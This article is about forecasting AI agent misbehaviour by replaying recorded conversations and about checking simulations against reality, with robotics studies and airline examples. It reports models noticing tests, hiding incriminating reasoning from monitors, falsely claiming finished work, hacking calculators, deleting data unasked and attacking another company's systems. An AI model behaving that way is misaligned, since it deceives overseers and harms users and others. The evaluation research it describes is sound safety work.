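When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though this filter can't catch runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

### Limits of replaying one reply

The conversation has to stop after the new model's reply because the customer wrote the next recorded message in response to the old model. If the old model asked for a booking number and the new one asks for a surname, the recorded answer no longer fits. Continuing would require a simulated customer, which would introduce its own errors. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures.

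Stopping there hides problems that build up over several of the new agent's replies, such as forgetting a promise it made two messages earlier. The prefix also contains the old agent's replies, so the new agent sometimes starts from confusion it would not have caused. The traffic error, which includes the effect of these inherited replies, was at most a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.4. This is reassuring when one chat model replaces a similar one.

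Replay is less reassuring when the new model can do something the old one couldn't. If the airline's new agent can issue refunds, customers will start asking for them, and the old logs contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change. A model can also do damage in a setting that the replayed traffic doesn't represent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face while working on extremely difficult problems from a test of hacking skill. Replaying ordinary coding sessions probably wouldn't have forecast that attack.

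Rare failures set another limit. The chance that a failure with rate r appears at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a simulation of one million replies has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester needs about 3/r replies, where r is the failure rate, or 30 million in this case. By the same rule, an airline that replays 400 conversations and sees no wrong cancellation can rule out only rates above about 0.75 per cent. OpenAI puts the limit for its own experiments at one in 200,000 messages.

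Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. At a rate of 2.9 per 100,000, a behaviour would occur about 20 times on average and have a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, which brings the total risk of missing at least one to 5 per cent. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, any undiscovered misbehaviour was probably rarer than about one in 35,000 replies.

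One remedy is to replay more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correct for their overrepresentation. If disputes make up 1 per cent of the airline's traffic and the new agent fails in 20 of 10,000 replayed disputes, disputes contribute 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 per cent to the overall failure rate. A random sample would need a million conversations to catch the same 20 failures. But the tester has to know which kinds of conversation are likely to produce failures, and failures outside disputes remain just as hard to find.

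All these counts depend on the graders' accuracy. Five of the 20 behaviours occurred fewer than ten times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about ten per 100,000, more than the rate for any of the five. The comparison after release can't reveal such a mistake, because the same grader measures both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all cases in each, the forecast looks accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

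New kinds of misbehaviour are hardest for a grader to recognise. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the monitor that grades its coding agents by removing the description of the misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it gave 95 per cent of them at least the next lower rating. The grader also has to read the model's reasoning to identify several kinds of deception. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and a model that writes down less can appear to have improved.

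### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In April 2026, it replayed recorded GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 and estimated, among other things, that 0.056 per cent of the new model's replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. It described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

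In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, OpenAI says it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates because it had changed the simulation too much. It promises to make such a comparison possible in future. The card instead gives new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a 40 per cent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and a fall of about 30 per cent in false claims of finished work. OpenAI tested each category at the 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one category in ten could appear to change by chance.

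The same card does include a check of the simulated environment, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. Chance could explain most of the errors for unsafe content, but several of those for misaligned conduct were too large to be due to chance, so some environment error remains.

OpenAI forecast that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 in its own employees' coding work. It reports seeing increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use inside the company. Of the forecasts in the later cards, this one comes closest to being confirmed, but readers can't judge how accurate it was without the real rates.

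The September Astra card contains another forecast for internal coding work. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. The difference is too large to be chance, though it rests on only 107 flagged runs. The card's alignment chapter does not compare Sol's earlier forecasts with outcomes.

Changing the simulation between releases is reasonable because much of the error came from it, but each change needs a new calibration check. OpenAI could run the improved simulation on the prefixes it had before an earlier release and have people who haven't seen the outcomes finalize the forecasts, much as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4 in April.

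## What a simulation fitted to one deployment says about others

OpenAI's replays draw on the users of one service. The more closely a simulation fits one group of users, the less it may show about other users. The same applies to an airline that has spent months fitting simulated customers, time-outs and fare rules to its own logs. This matters if a second airline wants to use the results, or if an outside tester wants one simulation that covers both airlines.

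### Generality, realism and precision

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. He wrote that a complete model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not have solved the equations, and even a solution would have been too complicated for anyone to interpret.

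So biologists sacrifice generality, realism or precision. Many fishery biologists sacrifice generality. They keep only the parameters that matter for their organism's short-term behaviour, measure them fairly accurately and get precise predictions for that one situation. Others sacrifice realism and write general equations that omit factors such as time lags, much as physicists ignore friction. Levins preferred to sacrifice precision and predict only which of two quantities would be larger.

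A simulation fitted to one airline resembles the fishery model. A finding such as "agents break the refund rules more often when customers insist" is closer to what Levins preferred. It might hold at many airlines, but it doesn't predict the failure rate at any of them.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the three aims don't always conflict. They call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. By these definitions, adding a variable can make a model both more general and more realistic. Suppose the tester adds an adjustable time-out rate to a simulation that had no time-outs. The rate can be zero, so the new version covers every airline the old one did, as well as those whose systems time out.

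A template with an adjustable rate can represent different airlines, but producing a forecast requires setting the rate. A copy calibrated to 4 per cent represents only airlines with about that rate.

Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that he had never claimed the aims couldn't improve together. He pictured the models available at a given time as points in a bounded region. A poor model, far from the boundary, can become both more general and more realistic, but at the boundary, improving one makes the other worse. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if doing so always improved everything.

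He also pointed out that extra detail can make a model less realistic. For example, a model that says plants need nutrients is correct, but one that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. A tester can make the same mistake by replacing a general "the tool failed" with two specific error messages, when the airline's tools fail in a dozen ways.

*The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (Matthewson and Weisberg, 2009) distinguishes three claims about how two modeling aims can conflict. The strongest is a strict trade-off, in which any gain in one aim reduces the other. A weaker claim is that the two cannot increase together. The weakest, named after Levins, is that the two cannot both reach their maximum.

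No single fitted value can be accurate for deployments that differ, such as two airlines whose systems time out in 4 per cent and 10 per cent of conversations. But a tester with enough data can fit a separate copy of the simulation to each, so in practice this limit depends on the budget.

Suppose customers give up 30, 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the time at four airlines, and the tester can collect and label 400 conversations. If all 400 come from one airline, the margin of error there is about 5 points, but the tester learns nothing about the other three. With 100 from each, the margin is 9 to 10 points at every airline. Pooling those 400 gives an average of about 50 per cent with a margin of about 5 points, but that average is wrong by 10 to 20 points for every airline. A 5-point margin at all four would require 1,600 conversations.

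*The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly treats a related trade-off as dependent on context rather than as a strict theoretical limit. Some testers, however, cannot get the data at all.

### Replaying public conversations

Most people outside the AI companies can't see users' conversations, because the companies keep them private. The main public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

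Williams and colleagues measured how much accuracy a tester loses by using WildChat conversations instead of a developer's own traffic. They replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the forecast rates of behaviours with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent traffic. If a behaviour occurs ten times per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24. The difference in average error is very unlikely to be due to chance.

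WildChat also correctly identified the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing, but a tester who relied on it would choose the wrong model more than a third of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 84 per cent accuracy reported earlier for replays of OpenAI's own traffic, because that figure covers only changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

An average also hides some large errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and reported that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. But WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate,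 even though the conversations were at least a year older than the model, so old prompts can evidently reveal a new model's peculiarities.

An outside tester loses accuracy but gets a test that anyone can repeat and that gives every company's models the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

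It isn't clear what this agreement means. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure common failings such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. Release dates could contribute too, because if newer models do better on both tests, the two rankings will agree whatever else they measure. Sheahan and Carroll had no real misbehaviour rates from the other companies to settle the matter. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might share that bias.

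Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to spot. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

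### Why the WildChat result does not cover agents

About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample contain at most two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting. The sample contains little of the tool use and long-running work in which agents go wrong. Replaying these conversations shows how a model answers a question, but not what it does after a booking tool returns an error for the third time.

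Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their categories as most relevant to agents, including false claims about finished work and about tools. They report that errors were about 37 times as large in these six as in the rest. The size of that difference is doubtful, because the average error for all eight kinds of misaligned conduct, which include these six, was a factor of only 3.6. The two figures can't be on the same scale, and a few rates close to zero may have inflated the larger one. It is more credible that errors were larger in the six, because a measure that allows for chance in rare events also showed a significant difference in that direction.

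Even for these categories, the real rates came from ChatGPT, not from agents working in a company's systems. Williams and colleagues say that public stand-ins for agents' work would need their own validation. They also doubt whether WildChat is as informative about other companies' models, since it came from ChatGPT users.

The extra error is probably smaller than an airline should expect if it uses another company's logs. WildChat and ChatGPT are both general chat services built on OpenAI's models, so they resemble each other more than an online shop's service desk resembles an airline's. Even with identical tasks, one agent's success rate differed by 11 percentage points between two groups of Americans.

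### Simple and detailed simulators in robotics

Robotics researchers have compared simple and detailed simulators by training robots in each and then trying them in the real world. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking Sim2Real* with a four-legged robot that had to navigate to a point in an unfamiliar building without a map. In all their simulators, a control program observed the scene once a second and set a speed and direction. The simple version moved the robot directly to where that speed and direction would take it. The detailed version calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second.

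The researchers then ran the programs on a real robot, Spot, in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each kind of training. The programs trained in simple simulation succeeded every time. Those trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40 per cent and about 67 per cent of runs.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. Simple simulation ran so much faster that the robot got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The programs trained on detailed physics also adapted to the quirks of one simulator. For one robot, a program trained in the first detailed simulator succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time there but only 22.3 per cent in the second, which is the kind of loss of generality Levins described. The detailed physics was also partly wrong for Spot, whose manufacturer keeps its leg-control software secret.

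They limit the conclusion to tasks a robot can perform through high-level commands such as "move forward". They expect detailed physics to be essential for delicate handling of objects.

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls. The whole study involved more than 10,000 real trials. More realistic simulated images raised the success rate on the real robot, though going beyond the medium setting added little. More realistic simulated physics helped less.

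The two results are compatible because the experiments held different things constant. Truong and colleagues compared simulators under limits on computing time, so a more detailed simulator gave the robot less practice. Jin and colleagues gave every setting 100 demonstrations per task, so added detail did not reduce the training data. The simulators were also unrealistic in different ways, and omitting something is often safer than getting it wrong. Jin and colleagues deliberately set gravity and friction to extreme values, whereas the simple navigation simulator left out only what Spot's own software would handle.

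Both studies measure how well a simulator trains a robot, not how well it forecasts the robot's success. A simulator can be good at one and bad at the other: the difficult simulated customers improved an agent's training but made forecasts worse. Truong and colleagues also ran the same routes in simulation, which gives some indication of forecast accuracy. Simulated success was 20 points too high for one set of programs trained on detailed physics and almost 48 points too low for the other. For the programs trained in simpler simulation, it was at most 20 points too low. This is weak evidence that simpler simulators forecast better, because each figure rests on 15 runs and the programs differed along with the simulators.

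### Varying the settings over a range

One way to keep some generality is to run the simulation under many settings instead of one. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Jin and colleagues express the aim as

supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR)

where p_real is the distribution of real situations, p_DR is the distribution of simulated ones, and "supp" (the support) means everything that can occur under a distribution. Every real situation should be possible in the simulation, but it need not be equally common in both.

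The experiment varied five things during training: table height, camera position, background, lighting and stray objects. Averaged over the five tasks, the real-world success rate rose from about 7 per cent with no variation to 38 per cent with all five varied. Varying table height alone raised it to about 27 per cent, but varying lighting alone raised it only to 13 per cent, so the choice of settings to vary matters a great deal.

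| Task | Real success, trained without variation | Simulated success, trained with all variations | Real success, trained with all variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 2.7% | 54% | 49.7% |
| Place an empty cup | 5.4% | 44% | 41.0% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0.0% | 49% | 11.5% |
| Stack two bowls | 26.2% | 65% | 63.1% |
| Place two bottles | 1.5% | 52% | 23.8% |

The simulated figures come from tests under conditions the robot had not met in training. They were good forecasts for three tasks and far too high for the other two, although the simulator, robot and training method were the same for all five. Varying the settings therefore made the robot more adaptable but did not make the simulated success rate reliable for every task.

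In testing, a range of settings can show where a conclusion holds. Take the two agents from earlier, one of which mishandles 5 per cent of time-outs that come with an error message and 40 per cent of those without, while its competitor mishandles 15 per cent of both. Suppose time-outs affect between 2 and 12 per cent of conversations, depending on the airline. The first agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4.8 per cent, and the competitor's from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. Neither range is much use as a forecast. But if a is the share of time-outs that come with a message, the first agent is better whenever

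0.05a + 0.40(1 − a) < 0.15

which means whenever a is above about 71 per cent. This holds at any airline, however often its system times out, and each airline can look up its own share. Averaging over all the settings would have hidden this and produced a failure rate that might not apply to any airline.

The method fails if the range of simulated conditions doesn't include those of the deployment. A tester who varies time-outs but always simulates patient customers learns nothing about airlines with impatient ones.

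Some choices, such as which language model plays the customer, don't lie on a scale. For these, the tester can follow Levins, who studied the same question using several models with different simplifications and trusted the results they shared. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. *Forty years of 'the strategy' (2006)* interprets this use of multiple idealised models as the core of his article. If an agent breaks the refund rules whichever of three models plays the customer, the failure probably doesn't come from one model's style. But the models may not be independent. Most of those tested as customers are too polite, so they could all agree and still be wrong about blunt customers.

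### A shared core with a fitted layer

Another approach is to build most of the simulation once and fit only a small part of it to each deployment. Truong and colleagues did this on a small scale. They measured the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds 6,000 times, then added random errors of that size to the simple simulator. The robot already succeeded on every run, but its route efficiency rose from about 83 to between 88 and 89 out of 100. The same simulator could be fitted to a different robot by taking new measurements.

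This worked because the core stopped at a boundary that many robots share, where the program chooses a speed and the robot's own software moves the legs. Airlines might have a similar boundary at the tool call. If they all offer a call to change a booking, the core can contain the booking database and the simulated customer, while the layer contains each airline's fare rules, time-out rate and mix of requests.

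The shared part can also improve estimates based on a small amount of local data. Suppose customers give up 50 per cent of the time at the average airline, and individual airlines' rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around that. A new airline has logged 25 conversations, and 40 per cent of its customers gave up. The standard error of that figure is also about 10 points, so the two sources are equally informative and the best estimate is halfway between them, at 45 per cent. Its margin of error is about 14 points, compared with about 20 from the 25 conversations alone. With 400 conversations, the airline's own data would get about 94 per cent of the weight. Statisticians call this method partial pooling. It works only if the new airline resembles the others, and would make the estimate worse for a budget airline whose customers behave quite differently.

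Mistakes in the core are a greater risk because they affect the simulation of every deployment. If the shared simulated customer never corrects the agent's errors, fitting the time-out rate to each airline won't fix that.

### Simple scenarios that test a mechanism

A tester can also use a simulation without trying to forecast a rate. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that many psychology experiments don't need to resemble real life because nobody intends to generalise their results to it. These experiments test what can happen, or whether a theory's prediction holds. One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could cling to a wire figure that gave milk or a cloth figure that gave none. The monkeys preferred the cloth figure, which counted against the theory that attachment comes from being fed, even though wild monkeys never face that choice.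 Mook accepted that researchers do need representative samples and settings to predict behaviour in a particular real setting.

Levins describes a similar practice in biology. To show that a common-sense expectation can be wrong, a modeller ignores factors known to have an effect and assumes unrealistic symmetry, so that the effect of interest stands out.

The airline could use this method to test whether insistence makes its agent break the refund rules. It would run 100 simulated conversations in which the customer asks for a forbidden refund once, and another 100, otherwise identical, in which the customer asks four times. If the agent pays in 2 of the first group and 30 of the second, repetition clearly affects it, and the airline has good reason to require a person's approval for refunds. It can make that decision without knowing how common insistent customers are. The 30 per cent figure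 depends on the wording of the requests and on a customer who always asks exactly four times, so it doesn't forecast how often the agent would pay forbidden refunds to real customers.

Such a test is much less informative when nothing goes wrong. An agent that refuses all four requests might still give in to a fifth, or to a customer who mentions a funeral.

Unlike Harlow's monkeys, a language model may suspect that a bare scenario is a test. The agent might refuse the refund for that reason, or grant it because it assumes that no real money is involved. Either way, the result would reflect a mechanism that operates mainly in tests. The airline can check for this by adding the repeated requests to conversations from its fitted simulation, and by asking another airline to do the same with its own. If repetition has a similar effect in both simulations, it probably matters at other airlines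 too, though each would still need its own logs to find out how many of its customers insist.

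## Checking simulated results against real runs

An airline that has fitted its simulation still has to find out how far it can trust the results. It could check whether the simulated transcripts look real, whether the simulation ranks agents correctly, whether it gives the right success rate, or whether it gives the right result on each scenario. Each check is more demanding than the one before, and a simulation can pass one and fail the next.

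### What each check can establish

A simulation's realistic appearance is the weakest evidence that its results match real runs. OpenAI's judge could barely tell simulated coding runs from real ones, but its score didn't measure whether failures occurred as often as in real runs. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from self-driving cars. It compares two world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after each driving command. The model with the better-looking video followed the commands less accurately. If a driving program braked in such a model, the video might not show the car slowing down.

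Correct ranking is more useful, but it doesn't show that the simulated success rates are right. Suppose three agents succeed in 40, 55 and 70 per cent of real conversations, and the simulation scores each of them 20 points too high, at 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The ranking is correct, so the airline picks the best agent. But if the airline requires a success rate of 85 per cent, it will deploy that agent even though it fails in 30 per cent of real conversations.

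A simulation can get the overall pass rate right and still be wrong about individual scenarios. Suppose the airline runs 100 scenarios once in simulation and once in reality, and the agent passes 80 each time but fails different scenarios.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 60 | 20 |
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 0 |

The two rates match exactly, yet only 60 results agree, and 20 of the 80 simulated passes are false clearances. Choosing the 20 simulated failures at random would do better, giving about 68 agreements and 16 false clearances. Developers who relied on this simulation would work on 20 scenarios that already work and leave the 20 real failures unfixed.

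A simulation that gave the right result on every scenario for every agent would also give the right rates and ranking. Approximately right rates don't guarantee the right ranking, because rates that are each within 3 points of the truth can still reverse two agents that differ by 2 points. The calibration error that Seshadri and colleagues used compares rates within levels of difficulty, so it is a finer check than comparing overall rates but a coarser one than comparing results on each scenario.

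Checking each scenario is harder with language-model agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing each scenario, two real runs agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Even a perfect simulation would match a real run no more often than that, and the agent would fail in reality on a fifth of the scenarios it passed in simulation. The airline should therefore run some scenarios twice in reality to see how much agreement is possible. It can also replay a fixed list of actions in both settings, which removes the agent's randomness and leaves only the simulation's errors.

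### Correlation and how to tune for it

Robot researchers have mostly checked whether simulation ranks programs in the same order as real runs do. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine programs that steer a wheeled robot to a given point. They set up a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, scanned it to make a virtual copy, and ran each program from the same starting points in both. They did 405 runs in each, and the real ones took about 40 hours.

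If program i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, their measure is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

The correlation for success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Nearly every program succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success on the real robot varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stops when it hits something. The programs had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts.

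Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error.

| | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for route efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
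| Pairs of programs in the wrong order, by efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Tuning for correlation also made the scores themselves more accurate here, though that isn't guaranteed. Based on the published figures, the average error in route efficiency (scored from 0 to 1) fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

However, Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same real runs on which they measured its success, so the second column shows how well the simulator was fitted to those runs and doesn't check the calibration. With nine programs, a correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Removing the sliding is still convincing because it corrects a known fault. Leaving out movement error is less convincing, since no real robot moves perfectly, and they suspect their model of the error was wrong. Tuning on two obstacle arrangements and checking on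 the third would have been a fairer test.

The correlation between simulated and real results can reveal badly matched simulations. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on an existing set of simulated tests and results on real robots, so programs that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. With simulations that copied the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

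### Rank violations

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and a measure of how well a simulation ranks programs. They say a simulation doesn't have to reproduce real behaviour exactly as long as programs that do better in real runs score higher in it. Pearson correlation can penalise a simulation that ranks programs correctly if its scores don't have a straight-line relationship with the real ones. It can also vary widely by chance when all the programs perform about equally well. Spearman rank correlation avoids the first problem but treats swapping two nearly equal programs the same as swapping two very different ones.

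Their measure weights each reversal by the real difference between the programs:

RankViolation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality put i and j in a different order, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ RankViolation(i, j)

Rᵢ is program i's real success rate, and N is the number of programs. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average, over all programs, of the worst reversal involving each program.

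Suppose three airline agents succeed in 50, 52 and 80 per cent of real runs. A simulation that reverses the ranking of the first two has an MMRV of (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 3, or about 0.013. One that reverses the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.28 + 0.28) / 3, or about 0.19. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much to the airline.

SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.924 across three kinds of task and six control programs. Developers often choose between such programs by how closely their predicted movements match recorded ones. That method did far worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

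### What robot evaluation uses now

Robot researchers still use both measures, and some now add a third. *ReVeal* (2026) reports Pearson correlation, MMRV and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between simulated and real success rates. The table shows all three for the agents that succeed in 40, 55 and 70 per cent of real runs.

| Simulated success rates | Correlation | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
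|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20 points |
| 42%, 62%, 61% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 6 points |

The first simulation is better for choosing an agent, and the second is better for forecasting how often an agent will fail. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to building world models for robot tests, says that simulated scores should preserve ranking, success rates and risks, but its main measure is a correlation.

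*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like the first row. It compares three control programs on two tasks in a reconstructed workspace. The simulation ranked the programs correctly on both tasks (MMRV was zero), with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons. Each rate comes from 15 trials, so these gaps amount to only one or two trials, though all five are in the same direction. The correct rankings are also weaker evidence than they sound, because three programs have only six possible orders and a random ranking would be right for one task in six.

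Studies often report high correlations from too few programs to support them. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared a world model with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robot trials, and found a correlation of 0.989 across eight programs. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found 0.96 against 752 real trials of picking up objects, but its estimates for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real trials. *DreamFAR* (2026) found only 0.71 across six combinations of program and task, and its simulation tended to overstate progress. *BWM* (2026) reports 0.978, but against another simulator, so the figure doesn't show whether either simulator matches reality.

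Some researchers pool tasks to get more data points. *H2RBench* (2026) combines 16 pairs of method and task because rankings of only four methods per task were unstable. However, pooling can produce a high correlation from differences between tasks alone. Suppose that in real runs, agents A and B succeed on 90 and 80 per cent of baggage questions, and on 40 and 30 per cent of flight changes. The simulation gives 80 and 90 per cent for baggage questions, and 30 and 40 per cent for flight changes. It ranks the wrong agent first on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.92.

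A good result from a check also applies only to the programs and conditions tested. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested three simulators with five newer programs on nine tabletop tasks.

| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

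SIMPLER did much worse than in 2024, although the robot and tasks had changed along with the programs. VLA-Arena ranked the five programs in the same order as the real runs did when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when they changed the lighting and image quality. Chance could explain some of these reversals, since each real success rate is based on about 45 runs and has a margin of error of up to 15 points.

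The study also found that unfamiliar objects hurt real robots' performance most, followed by rearranged ones. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena rearranged objects did far more harm than unfamiliar ones, so a developer using it would have worked on the wrong weakness. The airline can similarly check whether time-outs and impatient customers each lower an agent's success about as much in simulation as in reality.

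None of these measures shows what happened on each scenario. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran six programs on the same 90 real and simulated sessions, but its main comparison reduces these 540 pairs to one success rate per program. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV 0.002, but both results would be possible even if many of the runs that succeeded in simulation had failed in reality. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) say in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that control robots and other equipment, that researchers rarely measure whether each simulated pass carries over to the real world. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) say that simulation alone can't support rigorous conclusions about real success rates, even where it correlates well with reality. They pair each real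 trial with a simulation of the same situation.

Such pairs are only as reliable as the judgement of whether each run passed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, a language model judged success from the generated videos. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test in which the best of 13 such judges scored 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Paired runs on a test track and in a smart home

Self-driving researchers made an early comparison of single scenarios. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated two scenarios eight times on a test track after a car had failed them in simulation. Five runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the pedestrian dummy. In another scenario, which was safe in simulation, the car's smallest distance was 1.94 metres on the track and 5.85 metres in simulation. Track results also varied, with the smallest distance in one scenario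 ranging from 3 to 14 metres.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, developed this kind of comparison into a general method for agents and tried it in a smart home. They define two quantities for a scenario x drawn from a stated set and a stated condition for success:

Verdict fidelity = P(simulated result = real result)

False clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

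For the 100 airline scenarios above, verdict fidelity is 60 per cent and false clearance risk is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

In the main calibration runs, a fixed list of commands switched lights on and off in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, so an agent's randomness could not affect the results. The researchers used several tests of success, some applied only a fraction of a second after the command. SimuHome passed all 240 trials on every test.

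| Condition for success | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|
| The system reports the command complete | 240 of 240 |
| The system reports the light's new state | 20 of 240 |
| A camera sees the light in its new state | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in its new state after settling | 0 of 240 |

The 42 failures were brief. After a command to switch a light off, the camera could still show it on for up to a quarter of a second. A test that checked only the final state, as τ-bench does with its database, would have missed all of them. The delay is harmless for a lamp, but an agent that checks the result too soon could act on outdated information. The airline's agent might move a booking, read the record before it updates, and move the booking again.

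Because SimuHome passed everything, its passes gave no indication of which commands would fail. The false clearance risk of 17.5 per cent is therefore just the real failure rate in these trials. That rate depends on how many trials the researchers chose to run with very short delays, so it isn't a forecast of how often lights in that home would be late.

### Qualifying the camera and counting missing evidence

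Before a camera's evidence counted, Zhan and colleagues required it to show that it could tell on from off. They recorded five frames in each state and accepted the camera only if

|L_on − L_off| ≥ max(10, 20 × MAD)

where L_on and L_off are the median brightness in the two states and MAD is a measure of how much the brightness varies between frames of the same state. They fixed the dividing line between on and off before the trials. Two early sessions failed such checks, one at dusk because the camera couldn't separate two lights, and one at midday because switching a light made too little difference.

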